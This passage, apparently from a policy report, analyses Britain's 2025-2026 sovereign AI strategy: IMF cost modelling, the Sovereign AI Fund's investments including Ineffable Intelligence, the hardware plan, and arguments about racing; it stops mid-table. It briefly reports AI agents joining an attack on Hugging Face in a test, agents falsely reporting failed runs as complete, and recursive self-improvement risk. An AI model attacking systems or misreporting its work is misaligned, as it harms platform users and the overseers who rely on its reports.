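Bellon and colleagues modelled what would happen if a dispute or a market change raised the cost of adopting foreign frontier AI by 25 per cent. Many British firms would give up on adopting it, and the gain in output after five years would fall from 3.26 per cent to 0.54 per cent, a loss of about £82 billion a year. A British alternative that was 90 per cent as useful would recover around £40 billion of that. If the cost rose by 40 per cent, foreign AI would bring no gain in the near term, and the alternative would be worth £57 billion a year.

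These are large sums compared with the government's AI commitments of just over £2 billion, and Bellon and colleagues conclude that investment in domestic capacity has real insurance value. But they do not estimate how likely the disruption is, and they call the danger "more speculative" than Britain's other problems. If the 25 per cent rise had a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year, the insurance would be worth about £2 billion a year. Whether that is a good deal depends on the cost of building an alternative that is 90 per cent as good, which the paper does not give.

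The IMF staff advise Britain to secure the electricity, data centres, chip suppliers and skilled people it would need to expand quickly if it lost access to frontier models, rather than to copy those models. Open-weight (downloadable) models could partly replace them. The insurance argument therefore supports investing in computers and engineers much more strongly than it supports building a British rival to the American laboratories.

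### How far firms have adopted AI

The government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. According to Bellon and colleagues, 34 per cent of British businesses surveyed in mid-2025 said they used AI, compared with 36 per cent in the United States and an average of 37 per cent in the European Union. The British rate had nearly doubled in two years. British firms were more likely than average to use AI to process data and images, but less likely to use language models to write text.

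The 34 per cent figure is far above the 5 per cent that the government's growth model assumes for 2024, but the two numbers measure different things. Most surveys count a firm as a user if a few employees ask a chatbot to edit their emails, which may do very little for productivity. In June 2026 the UK government judged that intensive use across the economy was still some way off. In its research, 71 per cent of firms said that not having identified uses for AI was a barrier to adopting it, and 60 per cent cited a lack of skills.

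Building a better model in Britain would not remove either barrier. The government has offered over £200 million for training and trials of AI in workplaces, including a £100 million fund to test British tools in businesses. By April 2026 its partners had delivered over 1.7 million AI courses towards a target of training 10 million workers by 2030, though one worker can take several. Bellon and colleagues doubt that short introductory courses will produce the engineers and data scientists that firms lack. They also note that the government has stopped funding master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over.

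They estimate that clearer rules on where firms may use AI would add 1.7 percentage points to output after ten years, and that a larger supply of specialists would add 1.6. Together, the two policies would be worth over £90 billion a year in today's economy. Specialists take years to train, so this part of the growth case is also an argument for acting soon.

### Benefits to patients, pupils and scientists

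Ministers also argued that public investment would benefit people outside the AI industry. When UKRI, the research funding agency, helped launch the Compute Roadmap, it cited faster diagnoses, smarter energy supplies, progress on climate change and better public services.

The strongest results so far are in health. In a January 2026 update, the UK government said that AI now assisted with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and that hospitals were using it to halve treatment times for stroke patients. The X-ray figure measures how much doctors use AI, not how many cancers they caught earlier. The stroke claim is more impressive because a shorter wait for treatment matters directly to patients, although the update gives no method for measuring it.

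Schools and councils were at an earlier stage. Ministers announced trials of AI tutors that might eventually help 450,000 children from poorer families. They also wanted a tool that would halve the time councils take to process simple planning applications. A government system for marking the written work of eight- and nine-year-olds was 92 per cent accurate in a pilot, according to the Action Plan. These tools address ordinary demands on staff time, and a department could buy most of them.

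The best example of a benefit from AI invented in Britain is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Clifford cited an estimate that it had saved 400 million years of researchers' time. That number is hard to take literally, since nobody would have spent that long finding the shapes in a laboratory, but biologists everywhere use the predictions. Scientists in Britain and abroad got them at the same time and for free.

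## January to September 2026: the state invests in British AI companies

Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle as science secretary in September 2025, gave power as well as growth as a reason to invest in AI. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* in January 2026, Kendall (2026) said AI was now "the engine of economic power and of hard power". She warned that countries were using semiconductors as leverage and turning the AI supply chain into a weapon. She argued that Britain therefore could not depend entirely on others, especially in defence, finance and health. But she also said Britain should not try to build more data centres than America or China, and that it could instead win the race to adopt AI.

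Kendall (2026) went further in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech in April to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. She argued that power goes to the countries that master the "defining currency" of their age, which had once been navies, railways and power grids and was now AI. She said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier, and that models' abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. A country with no leverage over AI would, she argued, be at the mercy of those who had it. She called proposals to pause AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests.

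Her examples support only part of this. A country needs its own navy, but it could run a railway with imported locomotives. AI is more like the navy in one respect, because a foreign supplier can switch it off remotely.

In July Kendall wrote in *24 Months*, an essay for the government's new AI investment fund, that the next two years would shape Britain's place in the world like no others in living memory. She pointed out that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year for over a decade. At that rate it grows 16- to 25-fold in 24 months, so a country that starts late faces a much larger bill. But the same growth means that any computer Britain bought now would soon be outdated, as the ones Blair and Hague wanted in 2023 would have been.

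Her better evidence for haste is that British technology firms had "sold early, moved abroad", or lost to rivals with more support at home. The sale of DeepMind shows how hard such losses are to reverse. She also blamed the lack of large British platforms for the government's difficulties in making social media safer for children. That is less convincing, because British law applies to foreign companies that operate in Britain. Kendall had relied on that law herself in January, when she demanded that Elon Musk's company X stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised deepfakes.

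She wanted Britain to build a trillion-pound company, and cited Inmos, a chip-maker that the Callaghan government financed in the 1970s, as proof that the state could help. She credited Inmos with leading to Arm, now Britain's most valuable company, but engineers at Acorn, a Cambridge computer firm, designed the first Arm chip. In 1984 the Thatcher government sold Inmos to Thorn EMI, which sold it five years later to the Franco-Italian company SGS-Thomson. Inmos did leave Bristol with a generation of chip designers, which supports state funding for training more than state ownership of shares.

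### Three meanings of sovereignty

Ministers and companies use "sovereign AI" for at least three different things, which cost very different amounts.

The most demanding is ownership, where a country has its own energy, chips, data centres and models. Kendall acknowledged that some governments wanted this but said Britain did not. No country has achieved it. Even the United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan and on Dutch machines to equip them.

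The ability to change supplier is a cheaper kind of sovereignty. ai@cam comes close to this idea when it asks for an agenda that "preserves the ability to make strategic choices". A hospital has this ability if it holds its own data, has a contract it can leave, and employs people who could move its systems to another model within weeks. The new model could be American, French or free to download.

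Kendall chose a third meaning, holding something that others need. She wanted Britain to be a "keystone" in the world's technology, and her department spoke of a few strengths "so crucial that we can never be cut out", according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). The obvious model is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing them. But the Dutch government restricted their sale to China largely because the US government asked it to, so a keystone can bring pressure as well as leverage.

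The government must also be able to control a keystone and be willing to withhold it. Arm, whose designs are in almost every smartphone, would be Britain's best candidate, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it. AISI is a more modest candidate. When Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model could find unknown software weaknesses, AISI tested and confirmed the claim, and Kendall said other countries wanted to work with Britain as a result. But AISI could test the model only because Anthropic allowed it to.

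### How the fund works

The government invests mainly through the Sovereign AI Fund, which opened in April 2026 with £500 million. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital. Ministers let the fund invest without the usual approvals so that it can move as fast as a private investor. It normally invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, alongside private investors and on the same terms.

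Sovereign AI also offers things that private investors cannot. It advertises up to a million free GPU hours per company on public supercomputers, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. Companies it invests in get visa decisions within one working day, and the fund pays for the first ten visas for research staff. It can also introduce them to government buyers. Kendall said the Ministry of Defence had reserved £400 million for British innovation, including AI. In August, HM Treasury opened its £100 million competition for British AI firms that could improve public services.

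Public contracts may be worth more to a young company than the state's investment. The company earns income without giving up shares, and a hospital or regiment that uses its product can vouch for it to other customers. Contracts also address the problem Flowers saw in the Alvey programme, which funded technology without regard to who would use it.

The first support went to seven companies, which the government named in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026). The fund bought shares in Callosum, which writes software that lets different kinds of chip work together. Another six received computing time:

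- Prima Mente, which studies brain diseases
- Twig Bio, which designs microbes for manufacturing
- Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the physical world
- Cursive, which develops AI agents that learn from use
- Doubleword, which helps organisations run AI on their own machines
- Cosine, which makes coding models for defence and other regulated industries

In return for the computing time, several of the companies gave the fund a right of first refusal, meaning the chance to invest before others in the company's next funding round. This is a sensible way to let the public share in any success, but the right is worth little if the company's price has risen beyond what the fund can afford.

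By the end of July the fund had bought shares in five companies, according to *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). They included the chip designer OLIX. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) reported that they also included Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis founded inside Google's parent, Alphabet. The government counts a company as anchored in the UK if its founders, leadership, headquarters or much of its staff are there, evidently regardless of who owns it. Odyssey qualified despite its operations in California.

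### Ineffable Intelligence

On 27 April the fund announced a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, who had run DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning. In this method a system tries things and learns to repeat whatever earns a reward defined by its designers. Silver's team used it for AlphaGo. Silver wants to build a system that learns from its own experience, rather than mainly from human writing as language models do, so that it is not limited to what people already know.

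Ineffable says its mission is "to make first contact with superintelligence". In the announcement of a deal with Google Cloud (2026), it promised a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge from its own experience", from simple movements to major scientific discoveries. The company expects this system to reinvent and then surpass language, science and mathematics, an achievement it compares to Darwin's.

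The investment in Ineffable is the closest the British state has come to paying for general AI, but ministers described it more cautiously. The science department promised breakthroughs in science, medicine and engineering in its announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026), which did not use the word "superintelligence". The state-owned British Business Bank, which invested at the same time, called Ineffable an "AI superintelligence company" in the first sentence of its own announcement.

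The bank put in $20 million. The fund did not disclose its own share, but £10 million, the top of its usual range, is about $13.5 million. Investors valued Ineffable at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, so the state would own roughly

($20 million + $13.5 million) ÷ $5 billion ≈ 0.7%

If Ineffable became Kendall's trillion-pound company, the state's 0.7 per cent holding would be worth about £7 billion, less any dilution from new share issues. That would be an excellent return, but such a small stake gives almost no say in how the company is run. Ministers announced no board seat, no veto over a sale and no right for AISI to test what Ineffable builds. They could use the National Security and Investment Act against a worrying takeover, but that power does not depend on owning shares.

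Ineffable also probably did not need the money. Its first funding round raised $1.1 billion, a European record for a company at that stage and well above the reported price of DeepMind in 2014. The state contributed about 3 per cent, and private investors, including Sequoia, Lightspeed, Nvidia and Google, provided nearly all the rest. Josephine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, said the fund's job was to ensure that founders like Silver never have to choose between their ambition and their home. But Silver had already set up in London, and the state's involvement may matter more for visas and public contracts than for capital.

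Ineffable does not end Britain's dependence on American technology, because it will train its systems on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* observes that policymakers like to point to such a laboratory even when its compute comes from America.

Kahn reports that one of Ineffable's new leaders, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover better reinforcement learning methods, and he takes the appointment as a sign that Ineffable will automate part of its own research. If that automation goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little human help. The government therefore funds AISI to study loss of control while owning shares in a company that may work on one of its possible causes. The public investment is too small to speed up Ineffable's work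 much, but the government could easily have asked for a right to test the company's systems.

### What the money can buy

A million GPU hours sounds like a great deal of computing. A thousand chips running day and night use 24,000 GPU hours a day, so the grant lasts them

1,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 42 days

For comparison, Meta reported that it used 30.8 million GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. If leading models have since grown at the rate in Kendall's essay, a comparable model in 2026 would take 16 to 25 times as much computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using far fewer GPU hours, 2.8 million, for its V3 model of December 2024, although that figure excludes experiments before the main training run.

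| Use of compute | Millions of GPU hours |
|---|---|
| The fund's largest grant to one company | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.8 |
| All 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI computer, for a year | 48 |
| A leading model in 2026, extrapolated from Llama | 490 to 770 |

The grant is thus about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of what a leading model would need. A rough comparison of costs gives a similar share. If a GPU hour rents for £2, the grant is worth £2 million, or 0.2 per cent of the £1 billion that an advanced model costs to train. A small company can do useful work with this, especially on biology or more efficient methods, and DeepSeek's example suggests that clever engineers can partly make up for limited computing power. But the grant is not enough to train a rival to the best American models. Even the whole of Isambard-AI, used for nothing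 else for eight months, could only produce a model on the scale of Llama 3.1.

The whole fund, £500 million (about $675 million), is small by the industry's standards. It would pay for half of one advanced training run. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 170 times the size of the fund.

Other governments have announced larger sums, though for different purposes. In 2024, India approved about £1 billion for its national AI mission, and Canada set aside C$2 billion (a little over £1 billion) for AI computing. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Japan has promised more than ¥10 trillion (around £50 billion) in support for chips and AI by 2030. France's total of over €100 billion came mostly from private investors. A fair comparison would also count Britain's spending on public computers, which brings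 its total roughly level with Canada's or India's but far below Japan's.

Size matters less when a company is young, because £10 million could be most of its money. The fund says it usually invests early, yet some of its best-known investments have been in companies that others were already eager to finance. In November it joined a round of more than £500 million for the chip designer Fractile, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Ten million pounds would have bought less than 0.2 per cent of Fractile. If the fund's purpose is to help start companies that would not otherwise exist, Callosum is a better sign of success than Fractile.

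### The hardware plan

In June the government published its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which promised over £1.1 billion of "public and private investment" for British chips. The main items are:

- £750 million for a new supercomputer for the AI Research Resource
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture fund run by the American firm Playground Global
- £120 million to help companies develop and test AI hardware
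- £80 million for skills, including doctoral places in chip design
- £18 million for research on hardware security

These add up to £1,118 million, two-thirds of which is for a single £750 million computer. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* notes that this computer is separate from the £750 million machine in Edinburgh.

Of the plan's £750 million, £400 million is for specialised chips, and £150 million of that is an advance market commitment, a promise by the government to buy a product that does not yet exist if someone makes it to the required standard. A start-up can show investors the promise as evidence of a first customer, and taxpayers pay only if the chips work. The commitment is for inference chips, which run finished models rather than train new ones. This is a sensible place to start because Nvidia is harder to compete with in training.

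Kendall argued that if Britain won just 5 per cent of a chip market worth a trillion dollars, it would earn $50 billion in revenue. That would be harder than Kendall implied. Arm's revenue was about $4 billion in the year to March 2025, so Britain would need the equivalent of about a dozen more companies of that size. Much of the revenue would also go to the foreign factories that made the chips, because no factory in Britain can produce the most advanced processors. The plan acknowledges this and says that Britain will not try to copy every part of the supply chain.

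### The £20 billion letter

In late September a group of companies told ministers that this was far too little. Their open letter asked for at least £20 billion over five years, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. That total is 40 times the size of the fund and works out at £4 billion a year. The signatories wanted the money for computers, power, data centres and networks, along with a fast route for urgent government purchases and support for British models. They warned that countries without these would depend on decisions made elsewhere.

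Besides ordinary spending, the total would include co-investment and procurement guarantees, under which the state promises to buy services it might have bought anyway.

Many of the signatories sell what they asked the government to buy. Cosine wants to build a British model, BT runs networks and data centres, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Isambard-AI. Kainos and Sopra Steria already supply computer services to government departments, and PA Consulting advises them. BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech are also among Cosine's partners in Lumen Sovereign, which Cosine presents as Britain's first sovereign frontier model, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI*. Although the letter is about British independence, several signatories have foreign owners. Leonardo's parent is Italian, Telefónica Tech's is Spanish, Sopra Steria is French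 and Hewlett Packard Enterprise is American.

They may still be right. Banks and arms manufacturers know what they would lose if a supplier cut them off, and the banks in Cosine's coalition buy AI rather than sell it. But they have backed Cosine through memoranda of understanding, which commit them to helping shape the model but don't require them to pay for it. A signed order would be better evidence that they fear depending on other suppliers.

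Lumen Sovereign also shows how flexible the word "sovereign" has become. City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports that Cosine will train it entirely on Isambard-AI, with compute awarded through the fund, and that customers will be able to run it inside their own systems. A bank could therefore keep using it if an American company withdrew its models. But Isambard-AI is itself American-built and uses Nvidia chips. If Cosine has only the usual maximum of a million hours, it has about 3 per cent of what Meta used in 2024. Cosine will need to find a task at which a much smaller model is good enough.

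The IMF staff's figure for the value of a good British alternative is about £40 billion a year if foreign AI became 25 per cent more expensive to adopt. Spending £4 billion a year on insurance against that disruption would break even if it had a 10 per cent chance of happening in any given year, assuming the money produced the alternative. The spending could be worthwhile at lower odds if the data centres also produced enough economic value in normal times. The letter's argument therefore needs evidence either that the disruption is likely enough or that the data centres would be valuable without it.

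### Who has cut off whom

The argument from dependence relies on suppliers restricting access, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. The United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese laboratories got round this by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, until a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 required American licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Its principle is worrying for Britain because the US government now claims a say over who may use a chip after someone has bought it and installed it abroad.

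Allies such as Britain, as well as rivals such as China, have had reason to worry about access to American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world and controlled the export of the most advanced closed models. It exempted Britain and 17 other partners but not Poland, Portugal or Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Then in December 2025 American officials suspended work on a technology agreement with Britain, the Tech Prosperity Deal, because of trade disputes. Chips and models kept arriving, but the suspension showed that the American government will use technology as leverage with Britain too. In April 2026 Kendall still described Britain as committed to the deal.

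Companies also impose restrictions. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israel had used Microsoft's cloud in the mass surveillance of Palestinians. This comes closest to what Kendall fears because, rightly or wrongly, an American company decided to enforce its terms of service by cutting off part of an American ally's military.

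Britain's own experience has been mild. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024 without making it available in the UK, then added the UK about 11 weeks later. No supplier is known to have withdrawn an important AI system from the British state.

The experience of Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, supports Kendall's wish to have the technology made in Britain. In May 2019 Arm told its staff to stop doing business with the Chinese company Huawei, because Arm's designs contained American technology and so fell under American sanctions. That October, Arm concluded that its main designs were of British origin and that it could go on supplying Huawei. The location of the engineers' work mattered even though Arm's owner was Japanese.

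### Would this money have protected Britain?

The fund would have done little to relieve a chip shortage. A country that loses access to new chips has to rely on those it has already installed, so the public supercomputers would have been more useful than shares in start-ups. Shares in Fractile and OLIX would not have helped soon, because both companies need foreign factories to make the chips they design. Huawei, for example, had a capable chip designer of its own, but in 2020 the United States forbade foreign factories that used American equipment from making Huawei's chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying it.

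The prospects are better if a company withdraws a model, because British organisations could switch to an open-weight one, provided they had somewhere to run it and people who could adapt it. Doubleword and Cosine both help customers run AI on their own machines. A few grants of computing time to companies like these may therefore have done more for British independence than the stake in Ineffable. Ineffable's superlearner does not exist yet, and if it is built, it will depend on Google's cloud.

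Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule aimed at China could leave this fallback further behind, a weakness that British ministers cannot fix. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented American chips.

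Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) responds to comparisons of the fund with Nvidia or Japan by saying that it wants a "sovereign edge" instead of a "sovereign wall". The fund plans to invest in areas where British companies might lead the world, and to make some of those companies indispensable. Protecting every part of the AI supply chain, the paper argues, would cost too much and cut Britain off from foreign breakthroughs. Kendall had compared this approach to Olympic funding. Britain won one gold medal in 1996, then concentrated National Lottery money on its best sports, and won 29 golds in 2012.

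This is the best answer available to a medium-sized country, and it makes the comparison with Nvidia's revenue less damaging. ASML became indispensable despite being far from the largest company in its industry. But the fund's niches are not very narrow. They are computing, new kinds of model, health, scientific discovery, and safety. In October the Budget gave the fund another £140 million and added physical and industrial AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The paper also announced a stake in Agon, which trains military AI on a simulated battlefield. Alvey, with £200 million of public money in the 1980s, chose four fields. The fund now covers six, so it has not yet made the hard choices that Kendall admired in sport.

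General AI also makes niches harder to defend. A company with a specialised model for coding or drug design may find that the next general model from America does the same job. Niches that depend on something scarce, such as health records, a laboratory or a chip design, should last longer. On that reasoning, the hardware plan and the health companies are more likely to give Britain leverage than a British frontier model is. Ineffable is a small investment with a low chance of a large return, and the state cannot influence the outcome.

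## 2025 and 2026: the arguments that Britain need not hurry

In April 2026, the month the Sovereign AI Fund opened, MPs asked two of Britain's best-known computer scientists, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Wendy Hall of Southampton, where the country stood in the "frontier AI race". Both objected to the question because they thought the government was chasing the wrong goal. Other opponents of haste argue that organisations change too slowly for a short delay to matter, or that a medium-sized country can copy the leaders cheaply. Others think that talk of a race is dangerous.

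### The wrong race

Lawrence had already complained that a race implies a single winner. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he added that Britain would not be "snatching a bronze" either. He expected the idea of a race to draw effort towards problems that most British people do not have. He compared politicians since ChatGPT to the crowds in the film *Life of Brian*, who are so anxious that they follow anyone who sounds confident. He complained that the science department took most of its advice from people with an interest in supplying AI, such as infrastructure providers.

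His counter-example was a project costing about £20,000, in which researchers at Cambridge and Liverpool were helping planning officers at South Cambridgeshire council to build their own AI tools for handling applications. He said that four months into the work there were "big announcements" that Google would solve planning for the whole country. At Lawrence's figure, similar projects for all of England's roughly 300 councils would cost £6 million, less than the Sovereign AI Fund may put into a single company. But he gave the figure off the cuff, and it probably leaves out the time of university staff. He also offered no evidence that the council now decides applications faster.

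Lawrence expected most of the next decade's innovation to come from "orchestration", software that directs existing models through a series of steps. He said an 11-year-old can do it, so a nurse who knows what is wrong with data entry on her ward could build the fix herself. He asked for only one government action. He wanted the competition regulator to use its strong existing powers over the largest technology companies, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, to make room for small British firms. This needed no new money and little new law. Lawrence is also chief scientist of an AI company, Trent AI, so he has a commercial interest.

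Hall had told MPs in 2023 that Britain "absolutely" needed its own large language model. She now argued for small ones, which a council or a class of students can run and alter without relying on a big company's platform. She wanted every hospital, firm and council to have "AI champions", trained staff who help their colleagues use the technology. She also thought Britain could lead the world in AI assurance, which means testing products before release, because it already had AISI and a new measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory.

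"I am one of the people who believe we still have time," Hall told the committee. She thought AI was moving more slowly than the companies claimed, and accused Anthropic of raising a false alarm about its Mythos model, as OpenAI had done about an early GPT model in 2019. However, AISI's tests supported Anthropic's claim. Still, as Hall said, companies can profit from alarm, which is a good reason to have their claims checked independently.

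Other academics have made similar complaints. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) draws on earlier work about researchers who chase record scores and end up using much the same methods. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology published in June 2026 by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, disputes the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between America and China.

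Britain would still depend on its suppliers if it dropped the words "race" and "AGI". Orchestration needs a capable model to direct, and for the most demanding work that usually means one whose price and terms an American company sets. When an MP asked whether Britain had in effect outsourced the development of its models to billionaires with no loyalty to the British state, Hall answered "Yes". A small model might be enough for a planning office, but it is a poor substitute in fields such as cyber defence, where the hardest tasks matter.

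Neither of them wanted the government to do nothing. Hall said that Britain would then "slip off the radar", because it was living on a legacy of research and other countries wanted to hire its experts. She said that AI professors "do not grow on trees". This is an argument for prompt spending on people, much like the one Stuart Sutherland made in 1972.

### Slow organisations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI would change society only as fast as people and organisations can change, and that people could keep control of it without drastic measures. The term does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

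Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological progress into four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, and adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use it. Diffusion comes last, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Each step has its own speed limit, and most of the economic effect comes only with diffusion. They therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades.

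The drug industry shows why a slow step matters so much. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new medicine takes four years to discover and eight years to pass its trials. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the total falls from 12 years to

4 ÷ 100 + 8 = 8.04 years

Drug discovery now takes about two weeks, but patients get a new medicine only a third sooner. Another hundredfold improvement in AI would save about two more weeks, while halving the length of clinical trials would save four years.

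Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the same case to criticise both sides. They argue that many people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases ignore clinical trials, while their opponents point to the trials without asking how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it on computers. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how soon it has its effects.

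Many British firms, for example, have yet to identify a use for AI. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarises the advice for public spending as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Resilience here means society's ability to withstand harm from AI and recover from it, whoever built the model. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence.

Slow diffusion of AI is a reason not to rush to build a British model, but it is also a reason to move quickly on training, data and reform. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around AI, for example, should start now.

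It is also much better at predicting growth than danger. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely in isolation inside its laboratory. Because the company can keep inventing without customers, the danger appears before the technology has begun to spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that work on governance and on making AI follow human aims is urgent. METR, an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The attack did not depend on institutions such as hospitals or banks first changing their procedures. Criminals can also adopt a new tool in an afternoon because they have no formal procurement process to follow.

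Whether AI could speed up its own development inside a laboratory depends partly on how well it does research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the first result of their testing programme. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a computing budget, no scientific help, and the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers.

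The agent did a lot of engineering and wrote two papers. Reviewers scored them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6 and rejected both. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewers had written the human teams' papers, so they were well informed but not neutral, and two papers are a small sample.

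### Following at a distance

If others are willing to pay for each new generation of AI, Britain could let them and use the results a little later through open-weight models. The Austrian institute for international affairs, oiip, finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months, and calls this the main way for second-tier states to get advanced AI. It regards complete self-sufficiency as impossible for nearly every country. According to a January 2026 article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories will probably follow closely even if an American one achieves superintelligence, just as other countries built atomic bombs after America did.

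Current prices favour the follower. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, it passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. A user could give every task to Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. Compared with using Opus for everything, the bill would be

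10% + 35% = 45%

This works only if the user can tell which tasks have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that, in tests of ten models in one agent program, 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Checking is cheap for software that either runs or does not, but checking legal advice could easily cost more than the user saves.

A follower also avoids the £1 billion cost of training an advanced model, though it still needs computers and engineers. It can keep a model it has downloaded even if the developer later goes bankrupt or stops publishing new ones.

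The drawback of following is the lag. If models' abilities double every four months, as Kendall said, a model six months behind the leader has about 35 per cent of its ability (1 ÷ 2^(6/4)). This hardly matters to an office that drafts letters, but it could matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newest model and can find weaknesses that the bank's older one misses. In normal times the bank would rent the newest model too, and keep the older, open one in reserve.

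That option disappears if developers stop selling their best models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. A country six months behind the best public models would be further behind the best unreleased ones.

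Governments may restrict access as well. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power preparing to fight a war with AI weapons would guard its best systems from third countries, which might leak them. A power that wants commercial dominance has more reason to sell. The Trump administration has leaned towards selling, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". British access to American models is therefore fairly safe as long as Washington keeps treating AI as an export.

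Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and British institutions cannot always use them. Hall told MPs that research security rules would stop her students in Southampton from working with a Chinese model. She understood the reasons, but compared the policy to refusing a cure for cancer because a Chinese company had made it. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Britain might well come under pressure to do the same.

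Western alternatives include Ergo and the trillion-parameter Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October. But China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so a country that rules out Chinese models may have to accept a longer lag or a lower score.

Cheap copying also creates a risk, because anything that lets Britain follow cheaply helps less careful groups follow too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. This risk is a reason to pay for defences and testing, whether or not Britain builds a model.

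### How talk of a race can start one

Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned against describing AI development as a race four years before ChatGPT. They treated this talk as a separate danger from an actual race, because people who believe there is a race may start racing. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict between states would rise.

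An invented example shows how this could happen. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. Winning is worth 100 points, and each loses 400 if there is a disaster. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2 per cent. A hasty developer beats a careful one nine times in ten, but the risk rises to 15 per cent. If both are hasty, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 20 per cent. The table gives one developer's expected score.

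| Its own choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 − 8 = 42 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
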